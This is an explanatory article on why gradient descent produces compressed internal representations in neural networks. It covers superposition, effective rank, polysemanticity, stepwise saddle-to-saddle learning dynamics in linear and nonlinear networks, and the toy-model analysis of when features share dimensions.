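# Why gradient descent produces compressed internal representations, and which features networks keep

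## What is a compressed representation?

A neural network computes its output through a series of intermediate lists of numbers, one for each layer, called its internal representations. In trained networks, these representations tend to be compact. A layer a few thousand numbers wide seems to hold millions of distinct properties of the input, and much of the variation in those numbers often runs along a few directions. Researchers call both of these facts compression, and they also use the word for the loss of information about the input. Engineers train networks to make small prediction errors, without asking for any of this compression, so we still need to explain why the representations become compact and which properties of the input they keep.

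### Layers, loss and gradient descent

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the standard definition of a layer. A layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each coordinate, giving the output h = σ(Wx + b). This output is called the hidden vector. Each of its m coordinates is a neuron, and m is the layer's width. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the entries of every W and b, which are called the weights. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, alternates such layers with attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

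Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a single position, −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

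Gradient descent lowers the loss L(θ) in small steps, where θ stands for all the weights together. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small positive step size. Training consists of many such steps.

The hidden vector does not appear in that loss. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why this matters, though it uses the example for another purpose. If we multiply all of a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that come next by M⁻¹, the model computes exactly what it did before. The loss is the same whether M spreads the vectors out, squashes them nearly flat or makes them unreadable. So the loss has no term for compactness or interpretability, and in Levine's judgement, current training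 methods produce AI whose internal workings even its engineers often cannot follow. If compact representations still appear regularly, the pressure must come indirectly, from the limited width, the statistics of the data or the optimiser's path from its starting point.

### Features, directions and interference

To ask what a hidden vector holds, one needs a unit of content. Elhage and colleagues call it a feature, and they concede that a satisfactory definition is hard to give (they consider three and do not tie themselves to any). The working notion is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", with a number f for its value, zero when the property is absent. Each feature has a fixed direction w in the hidden space, and with n features the hidden vector is the sum

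h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

A network may need several layers of nonlinear computation to work out whether a text is French. Only the last step, which combines the feature values into the hidden vector, is a weighted sum.

Suppose a layer of width 2 represents two features, with values 3 and 2, along the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so that h = (3, 2). We read a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This gives 3 and 2, the correct values. Changing one feature doesn't affect the reading of the other, because their directions are at right angles and so have a dot product of zero.

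If we tilt the second direction to w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1, the hidden vector becomes (4.2, 1.6). The reading along w₁ is now 4.2 instead of 3, and the reading along w₂ is 3.8 instead of 2. The extra 1.2 in the first reading, called interference, is the other feature's value, 2, times the dot product of the two directions, 0.6.

With two features in two dimensions, a different reading vector removes the interference. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to the tilted w₂, and its dot product with h is 4.2 − 1.2 = 3. This no longer works with a third feature in the same plane, because no fixed linear readings can separate three independently varying features in two dimensions. Levine's example has five features, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbours, 72° apart, are both active at strength 1, the reading along either one is 1.31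 instead of 1.

How much this matters depends on sparsity, which is how rarely features are active. Suppose each of the five features is active independently with probability p = 0.01. When the first feature is active, at least one of the other four is also active only about 4% of the time. A lone active feature still causes false readings of 0.31 on its two neighbours, but a nonlinear step after the reading can reduce errors of that size to zero. Some errors also increase the loss more than others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features, using as the loss the sum of Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² over all features, where f̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. In a language model, where nobody sets these weights, a feature is important to the extent that misreading it makes the predictions worse.

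### Three things called compression

The first kind is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition that also requires a single decoder to be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. Without that condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify.

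The features in a trained network are unknown, so their number has to be estimated. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites hidden vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The method calculates each direction's share of the total activation, takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares as the effective number of features, and divides by the number of neurons to get effective features per neuron. In toy models, where the true features are known, this measure correlates with the true value at r = 0.94. In real models, the autoencoder's errors carry over into the measure.

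The second sense concerns variance. Collect the hidden vectors for many inputs and compute their covariance matrix. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₘ are the variances along m perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their total gives shares qᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λₘ), and the effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, is

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues. As *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) spells out, it equals 1 when one direction carries all the variance and reaches the full number of dimensions when all carry the same amount. In four dimensions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 it is 2.56; with shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it drops to 1.18. The "compression" in the title of *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) is low effective rank, there for a covariance between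 token positions instead of hidden dimensions.

These two measures are easy to confuse because both are the exponential of an entropy. The count by Bereska and colleagues calculates the entropy from the shares of features, which can outnumber the dimensions, and a high value means strong compression. The effective rank calculates it from the shares of perpendicular directions, which cannot outnumber the dimensions, and a low value means strong compression.

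Low-variance directions can also carry information a model needs. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten highest-variance directions from the hidden vectors of six language models and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-1B scored 84.9% without those directions, compared with 83.8% when nothing was removed. With only those ten directions, it scored 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. OLMo-2-7B's score fell from 97.0% to 96.6% without its top ten directions, and to 15.5% with only those ten. Most of the information these models needed to answer the questions was therefore in the lower-variance directions.

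In the third sense, a representation is compressed when it discards information about the input, so that different inputs end up at the same hidden vector. A ReLU does this on a small scale, since it turns both −1 and −5 into 0. Whole language models, taken strictly, do not. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a transformer with smooth (real-analytic) nonlinearities and randomly drawn starting weights, different prompts give different final hidden vectors with probability one, and that any finite number of gradient steps preserves this. They made billions of comparisons in six language models without finding a collision, and their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the hidden vectors of a layer. Anyone who holds that such networks discard information must therefore mean something weaker: that the information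 becomes hard to extract, or drowns in noise or rounding. (Mutual information, the usual yardstick, needs careful handling for the same reason.)

The three senses come apart even in two dimensions. Assume independent features of equal variance:

| Representation in two dimensions | Features per dimension | Effective rank | Inputs that become indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | 1 | 2 | none |
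| The same, with the second axis shrunk tenfold | 1 | 1.06 | none |
| Five features in a pentagon | 2.5 | 2 | for example, all five equally active and none active |

Shrinking an axis nearly halves the effective rank but loses no information, since multiplying by ten restores the original. The matrix M above could do this without changing the loss. The pentagon has 2.5 features per dimension, compared with 1 for the shrunken pair, so it is more compressed in the first sense. It is less compressed in the second sense because its five evenly spaced directions spread the variance evenly over the plane. It also loses information, because the five directions sum to zero and an input with every feature equally active therefore produces the same hidden vector as one with no active features.

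### Superposition is not polysemanticity

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earlier observation of such neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who described neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". The 2022 paper also warns that superposition and polysemanticity are related but different.

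A rotation shows the difference between polysemanticity and superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features that lie along the two neuron axes and turn both directions by 45°, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, the readings are still exact, and there are still only two features in two dimensions. The rotation changes polysemanticity because that depends on how the feature directions sit relative to the neurons, but it cannot change superposition, which depends on the angles between feature directions. The neuron axes matter only because σ acts on each coordinate separately, which Elhage and colleagues argue may encourage features to line up with them.

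If a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features. The reverse doesn't follow, so polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. Rotations are one reason, and another is that polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with room to give every feature its own dimension. Neurons can also be mislabeled as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to inputs containing ambiguous words. In about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form, as two sentences about different kinds of "bank" would, rather than involving different concepts. It also cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns among the top inputs for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

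### Where one direction per feature is not enough

The sum h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ assumes that every feature has a single direction, but some features in real models don't. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional if it cannot be split either into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as labels for dog breeds might. They found candidates in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, where the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for arithmetic with days and months.

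*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feature can lie along a curve even when a linear probe, meaning a single fitted linear reading, recovers it well. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in the current line, which helps it predict line breaks in fixed-width text. A linear probe recovers this count from the hidden vector with an R² of 0.985, but the average hidden vectors for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional component with the one for a different count, the model's line-breaking changed. They explain the curve as a compromise between 150 perpendicular directions, which would use too many dimensions, and a single line, which would leave the different counts too hard to tell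 apart.

Representations that form a curve may not encode a continuous variable. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether positions between weekdays on the circle mean anything. They moved the hidden vector at a steady pace around the ring at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had reported that the time of day shifts the vector towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues found a shift of at most 6.3°, while adjacent days lie 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the vector along the ring barely changed the hour that the model predicted. For weekdays at least, seven separate points that happen to form a circle fit the evidence better than a continuous variable.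 The character count is harder to explain as a set of separate points because it has 150 closely spaced values.

The number of features, n, therefore depends on what we count as one feature. The character count can be treated as one quantity, as the ten dictionary directions that Gurnee and colleagues found for it, as a six-dimensional subspace, or as 150 separate values, and n changes accordingly. Engels and colleagues propose keeping the idea of superposition but replacing single directions with small subspaces that overlap only slightly and far outnumber the layer's dimensions. Interference works the same way in this version. The single direction is still a useful model for properties that are present or absent, or that vary in strength, but any count of a layer's features depends on the decision to use that model.

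## How does prediction error create a feature?

The loss does not mention hidden vectors, so their directions can come to stand for properties of the input only through the gradient. Take a network with one hidden layer and output f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + … + aₘhₘ(x). Here hᵢ(x) = σ(wᵢ·x) is the activity of neuron i, wᵢ holds its incoming weights and aᵢ its outgoing weights. The prediction residual r = y − f is the part of the target y that the network does not yet predict. If the loss is half the average squared error, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

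daᵢ/dt = E[hᵢ r] and dwᵢ/dt = E[(aᵢ·r) σ′(wᵢ·x) x],

where E averages over the training data and σ′ is the slope of σ. The outgoing weights follow the correlation between the neuron's activity and the residual (an average product, with no means subtracted). The incoming weights turn towards inputs on which more activity would reduce the error.

Language models use −log p instead of squared error, but the rule has the same form. The model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The residual for a token's score is the outcome (1 if that token came next, 0 if it didn't) minus the probability the model gave it. Suppose a neuron has activity 1 on French text, which makes up a tenth of the data, and 0 elsewhere. In French the next token is "le" 5% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The average product of activity and residual is 0.1 × (0.05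 − 0.01) = 0.004, so the weight from this neuron to "le" rises. It stops rising once the model's average probability for "le" on French text reaches 5%. The neuron still detects French as well as before, but a direction grows only while it predicts something that the rest of the network still gets wrong.

Each of the two rates also depends on the other set of weights. If wᵢ is close to zero, the activity hᵢ is small, so aᵢ barely changes, and if aᵢ is close to zero, wᵢ barely changes. A neuron whose weights start near zero therefore learns slowly at first and faster as they grow. This feedback favours some features over others, and for part of training it leaves the hidden layer compressed in the second sense, with most of its variance in a few directions.

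### The linear case, solved exactly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, removed the nonlinearity from the network and solved the equations for its training. The network computes W₂W₁x, which is a linear function of the input, but its training is nonlinear because the two weight matrices multiply each other. They also assumed whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Training then depends on the data only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs one pattern across the inputs with one pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns are correlated.

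A mode is the closest thing to a feature in this model, but it doesn't have to match a property a person would name. Properties that tend to occur together and predict similar outputs can end up in the same mode.

Suppose each mode starts with a hidden direction of its own, at right angles to the others, with a small incoming weight a and a small outgoing weight b. The network's current strength for the mode is u = ab, and the residual is s − u. The general rates reduce to

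da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u).

By the product rule, du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If a = b, which is roughly true after a small random start, this becomes

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because the factor u is small, and it levels off as the remaining error, s − u, approaches zero, so u follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from u₀, u reaches half its final value after a time of about ln(s/u₀)/(2s). For u₀ = 0.001, that time is 1.04 for a mode with s = 4 and 3.45 for one with s = 1.

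The next table shows these two modes during training. Because the inputs are whitened, the hidden vector's variance along a mode's direction is proportional to a², which equals u. We can therefore compute the hidden layer's effective rank from the modes' values of u.

| Time | Strength of the mode with s = 4 | Strength of the mode with s = 1 | Effective rank of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
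| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 1.65 |

If training stops at time 2, the network has learned nearly all of the stronger mode and 5% of the weaker one. Its weights are close to rank one, so nearly everything it computes passes through a single hidden direction. The second direction is mostly missing only because training stopped before the network could learn it.

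Starting from a smaller value makes the steps more distinct. With u₀ = 0.000001, the two half-times become 1.90 and 6.91, so the gap between them doubles from 2.4 to 5.0. The rise from 10% to 90% of full strength still takes ln(81)/(2s), which is 0.55 for the stronger mode and 2.20 for the weaker. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that as the initial size shrinks to zero, the waiting times grow like the logarithm of its inverse while the transitions keep a fixed length. In this limit, the prediction between transitions equals the correlation matrix cut down to its strongest modes. Each such state is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction, so researchers call the pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

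The derivation assumed that the weights already line up with the modes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) showed why weights that start small and random soon line up during training. Early in training, the part of the weights along each mode grows like e^(st). If the weights start at a size of about ε, then when the part along the strongest mode reaches order 1, the rest has only reached about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. For ε = 0.001 and singular values of 4 and 1, that is about 0.006. If the two singular values are equal, the modes grow together and there is no plateau between them.

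Saxe and colleagues compared their curve with simulations on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 target values generated by a branching tree. The curve matched linear networks with small random initial weights reasonably well. It also matched a network with the S-shaped tanh nonlinearity, though they expected that match to depend on the problem. Their equations also contain a penalty for interference, meaning overlap between the hidden directions of different modes. The penalty pushes these directions apart until they are perpendicular, so this linear network never uses superposition. If the hidden layer has only m units, too few for all the modes, the network ends up with only the m strongest.

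### Alternating Gradient Flows

The modes separate less neatly in a network with a nonlinearity. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact solution with an approximate procedure for two-layer networks that start from very small weights.

1. All neurons begin dormant. Their weights are so close to zero that they add almost nothing to the output, and the residual is the entire target.
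2. Each dormant neuron has a utility, U = E[fᵢ(x)·r(x)], where fᵢ = aᵢhᵢ is its own contribution to the output, calculated with its weights rescaled to length 1. This is again a correlation with the residual. While the weights are tiny, their direction turns much faster than their length grows. Every dormant neuron can thus turn towards a direction of higher utility without affecting the others, because the residual stays practically constant.
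3. The length grows at a rate proportional to the utility. The procedure adds up each neuron's utility over time, and the first neuron whose total passes a threshold set by its starting length becomes active. This is the jump.
4. The active neurons now adjust together until the loss stops falling, which produces a sudden drop in the loss. What they still get wrong is the new residual. It gives every dormant neuron a new utility, and the procedure returns to step 2. It ends when no dormant neurons are left or the loss has reached a local minimum.

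In the linear network, the best available utility for a mode is s/2, and the procedure picks modes from strongest to weakest, as the exact solution does. It has to track perpendicular directions instead of individual neurons, because a linear network can mix its neurons freely without changing its output. Kunin and colleagues also applied the procedure to a simplified transformer that had only attention layers and no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into weights. The task was to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. The attention heads learned one at a time, each learning the direction of greatest input variance that no active head had covered.

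The fourth step has the most influence on which features a network keeps. A feature's utility depends on what the network has already learned, so a valid predictor can have a utility near zero if an earlier feature explains the same part of the target. In some networks, this leaves useful signals unlearned, which is called gradient starvation.

### Waves from modular addition

The most detailed nonlinear case is modular addition, where the network adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder, as a clock does with hours. Researchers had repeatedly found that networks trained on this task develop Fourier features, which are weights shaped like cosine waves, but could not say why or in what order. Kunin and colleagues trained a network of 18 neurons with a squaring nonlinearity on addition modulo 20. They encoded 0 as a list of 20 values and every other number n as the same list rotated by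 n places. The list was the sum of three cosine waves with Fourier magnitudes of 10, 5 and 2.5.

They proved that the weights of a neuron with the highest possible utility form cosine waves at the frequency with the largest magnitude. That utility grows with the cube of the magnitude, so the strongest wave starts with eight times the utility of the second and 64 times that of the third. Once a group of neurons has learned a frequency, that frequency disappears from the residual, and the remaining dormant neurons begin to learn the next. Learning each wave lowers the loss by the wave's squared magnitude divided by 20, so the loss falls in steps from 6.56 to 1.56, 0.31 and finally zero. In the experiment, gradient descent learned the three frequencies in this order, close to the predicted times, and the neurons ended up grouped by frequency.

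The target here is another shifted list of numbers. Waves appear because a single frequency is the part of this task that one neuron can best correlate with. A wave of one frequency and a copy shifted by a quarter turn together place the numbers on a circle. Engels and colleagues found the same shape for days of the week in language models. The resemblance is suggestive, but the theorem covers only the small network.

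The order also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Earlier experiments mostly used one-hot encoding, a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which gives all frequencies the same magnitude, so magnitude alone doesn't set the order. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to sequences of operations from any finite group, such as rotations and reflections of a polygon. Irreducible representations, the smallest blocks into which such a group's action can be split, replace frequencies. With one-hot encoding, the theory predicts that networks learn lower-dimensional blocks first, a tendency that is slight for pairs of operations and stronger for longer sequences. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) replaces squared error with cross-entropy, the −log p loss used to train language models.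 It proves that when the initial weights are small, each neuron still settles early in training on a single irreducible representation, or on a few closely related ones.

### When features barely move

All of these results require small initial weights. The linear equations show what can happen with large ones. If every mode starts with an incoming weight of a = 10 and an outgoing weight of b = 0, the network again begins by predicting nothing. But the rate du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) is about 100(s − u), so u approaches s exponentially, without a plateau, and the modes with s = 4 and s = 1 advance at the same relative speed. Gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant, so by the end of training the stronger mode has b ≈ 0.40 and a ≈ 10.008. Its incoming weight has changed by less than 0.1%. The network has fitted the data almost entirely by changing its outgoing weights, and the hidden layer still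 has an effective rank of 2.

This is a small instance of the lazy, or kernel, regime. A network with large random weights, or a very wide one with certain weight scalings, can fit its targets through tiny changes to each weight, so it behaves like a linear model on its initial random features. Prediction error still determines the outputs but creates almost no features. Real networks can lie between the extremes. When Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the size of the random initial weights in simulations, the plateaus shortened, but at intermediate sizes the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. They also found that a fast, exponential fall in the loss does not prove that a network is lazy. Linear networks that started from large weights of exactly the right low rank showed this fast fall yet still ended with low-rank weights.

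The steps also depend on the type of nonlinearity. In a linear network, differences between singular values cause the steps, and extra neurons have little effect on them. In a network whose neurons respond quadratically to their own incoming weights, chance differences between neurons at the start of training also cause steps. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². A neuron that starts at 0.002 reaches 1 at time 499, when one that started at 0.001 has reached only about 0.002. Tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, although their weights become nearly rank one early in training.

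Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure converges to true gradient descent, as the learning rate and initial weights approach zero, only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. For fully connected linear networks, they offer a conjecture that agrees with their simulations. They also concede that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps. This could be because a large model goes through so many small transitions that their sum looks smooth, or because the theory does not apply.

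### The optimiser can change the order

Real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from small random batches, but neither seems to change much for linear networks. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that batch noise leaves the stepwise pattern essentially intact. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extended the theory of diagonal networks of any depth from idealised gradient flow to finite steps, with and without random batches. Small initial weights still lead to nearly sparse solutions, with most coefficients close to zero, and the effect of the step size vanishes as the steps shrink.

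A different update rule can remove this ordering. Muon, an optimiser recently adopted for large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, keeps the singular directions of each weight matrix's update but sets all the nonzero singular values to about 1, so strong modes no longer grow faster. In the earlier example, a and b would grow at a rate of 1 for both modes, so u would be about t². The mode with s = 1 would be complete at time 1 and the mode with s = 4 at time 2, the reverse of the order under gradient descent.

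Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested what this does to the hidden layer. They trained a linear network to map four items, encoded differently in each of seven input domains, to the same four vectors in seven output domains, all through one shared hidden layer. During training, each input domain appeared with only two of the output domains. Both methods fitted the training pairs perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent ended with a hidden layer of rank about 4, the true dimension of the task, and also gave correct answers for combinations it had never seen. Spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of Muon, ended with a much higher effective rank and failed on the new combinations. So at least part of the compression in these networks comes from the optimiser's path, since the loss and the data were the same in both cases. (Weight decay, the usual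 pull of all weights towards zero, is a separate source of low rank.)

### Deeper networks

In deep linear networks, the feedback becomes stronger with depth. *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network* (Menon and Yu, 2025) restates a result of Arora, Cohen and Hazan that implies how fast a single mode grows. With N weight matrices of matching size, the factor 2u in the two-layer equation becomes N·u^(2 − 2/N). At u = 0.001, the factor is 0.002 for two layers and 0.0003 for three, so the three-layer network starts almost seven times more slowly.

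*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) finds a similar dependence with smooth nonlinearities. The length of the first plateau depends on how many layers start small, and the remaining layers only change it by a constant factor. If two layers start at size ε, the plateau's length grows like ln(1/ε). With three small layers, a tenfold smaller ε makes the plateau about ten times longer, and with four, about a hundred times longer. The plateau's length is also inversely proportional to the length of the vector E[yx], the plain correlation between target and input. After one calibration, this quantity predicted how long the plateau lasted in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

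This result complicates the idea that networks learn one feature per step. As a network with a single output number leaves the first plateau, it learns the target's features together, in a blend whose proportions depend on the target and the input covariance. Features with opposing effects can partly cancel, which prolongs the plateau. This is broadly consistent with the linear theory. A smooth network is almost linear when its weights are near zero, and a correlation matrix with a single output has only one nonzero singular value, so there is only one mode to learn. The analysis stops when the network leaves this plateau, so it does not show whether or how the network later separates the blend into its parts.

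*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved that the best direction for leaving the origin is biased towards low rank in the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value of the weights is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This guarantee is mild (a factor of 2 at layer 16), and again it covers only the first step.

Nobody has yet derived the full sequence of steps for a deep nonlinear network, let alone a standard transformer. Zhang and colleagues proved that the saddles of smaller networks carry over into larger ones for a general class of architectures that includes softmax attention, but they analysed the path between saddles only for two-layer models. They note that it is unclear which component of a transformer would grow at each step, since it could be an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer.

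## When does sharing a dimension lower the loss?

The linear networks that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved never use superposition, but adding a single nonlinear step at the output makes it possible. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy model with artificial features, and much of the later theory of superposition analyses that model or a close variant.

The toy model squeezes n feature values into m hidden numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The hidden vector is h = Wf, where f lists the feature values and column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ, so h is the familiar sum f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ. The output is

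f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The network estimates each feature by projecting the hidden layer's activations onto that feature's direction, adding a bias bᵢ and replacing negative results with zero. Training minimises the average squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. The model has no other task, which isolates the question of which features a narrow layer should store and along which directions.

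### What a linear network does

Without the ReLU, the network is linear, and Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear network of this kind does best by projecting the data onto its m leading principal components, the perpendicular directions that carry the most variance. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle (restated in Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*), so gradient descent has no worse local minimum to get stuck in.

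Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, show why overlapping directions don't help in a linear network. Take independent features with average zero, equal variance and equal importance. The reconstruction is WᵀWf, and WᵀW has at most m nonzero eigenvalues. Compared with storing nothing, an eigenvalue λ lowers the loss by 2λ − λ² times the variance of one feature. That factor is at most 1, so the network can lower the loss by at most m times the variance of one feature, whatever directions it uses. Three directions 120° apart in a plane, suitably scaled, lower the loss exactly as much as two perpendicular directions with the third feature dropped. Sharing can therefore do no better than giving m features their own dimensions, and when features differ in importance, it is best to keep the m most important ones. When Elhage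 and colleagues trained a linear network of width 5 on 20 features of decreasing importance, it learned the top five.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has one hidden dimension and two features, which we assume are independent and equally important. The network can give the whole dimension to the first feature and drop the second. The first feature then adds no loss. The best constant output for the second is its average, p/2, so the total loss is that feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4.

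The other option is to store the two features as opposites, with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and no bias. The hidden number is h = f₁ − f₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. For example, if only the second is active, at 0.6, then h = −0.6 and the outputs are 0 and 0.6. Errors arise only when both are active. With values of 0.6 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, and each is too low by 0.4, the smaller value. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss, summed over both outputs, is 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

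Sharing wins when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means p < 4/7, or about 0.57.

The ReLU is essential to this. A linear reading of f₁ − f₂ explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are, because half of the variance in h comes from the other feature. Shi and colleagues analyze a version in which features are either on or off. The linear limit is again one half, while the ReLU reading explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 99% at p = 0.01. Their threshold for sharing is p < 1/2, assuming the network outputs zero for a dropped feature. If it outputs the feature's average instead, the threshold falls to 1/3, so sharing still lowers the loss when features are rare.

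Now give the second feature an importance of r, no greater than 1, while the first keeps an importance of 1. Dropping the second costs r(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing costs (1 + r)p²/6, because errors on the first feature still count in full. Sharing now wins below

p = 4r/(2 + 5r),

which is 0.57 for r = 1, 0.44 for r = 0.5 and 0.16 for r = 0.1. An unimportant feature has to be rarer before it is worth the damage it does to an important one. The table gives the same condition the other way round, as the importance the second feature needs at each p.

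| Chance p that a feature is active | Cost of dropping one (equal importance) | Cost of storing opposites (equal importance) | Importance r above which sharing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.078 | 0.030 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.005 |

These figures compare only two of the possible solutions. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias. He found a third solution when both features are frequent and important. Its two weights are nearly equal, at about 0.71, so each output is half the sum of the two features and the features can't be distinguished. For equally important features, this merged solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature in a network with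 a bias. Without a bias, dropping one feature has a higher loss, p/3, and above p = 4/7 merging also has a lower loss than representing the features as opposites.

Elhage and colleagues mapped which solution training finds. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01, trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Their phase diagram has three regions: one where the network doesn't represent the second feature, one where that feature gets the whole dimension, and one, where features are rare, in which the two share it. Calculating and comparing the losses of the three corresponding candidates gave a similar map. At the boundaries of the calculated map, the loss curves of two candidates cross, so the best weights jump from one configuration to another. In McGrath's exact solution, however, some transitions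 are smooth, which he thinks explains a blurred patch in the diagram from the trained networks. Some settings also have two separate minima, so a training run can settle in the worse one.

### From two features to many

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, extend the comparison to any width. Suppose a network stores m features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. If it then stores one more feature in the direction opposite to one of the first m, only those two features interfere, so the arithmetic is the same as for two features in one dimension. Storing the extra feature removes the error that occurred whenever it was active, which lowers the loss by an amount of order p. Interference raises the loss by only order p², because it causes an error only when both features are active. For sparse, independent features, a solution without sharing is therefore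 never optimal.

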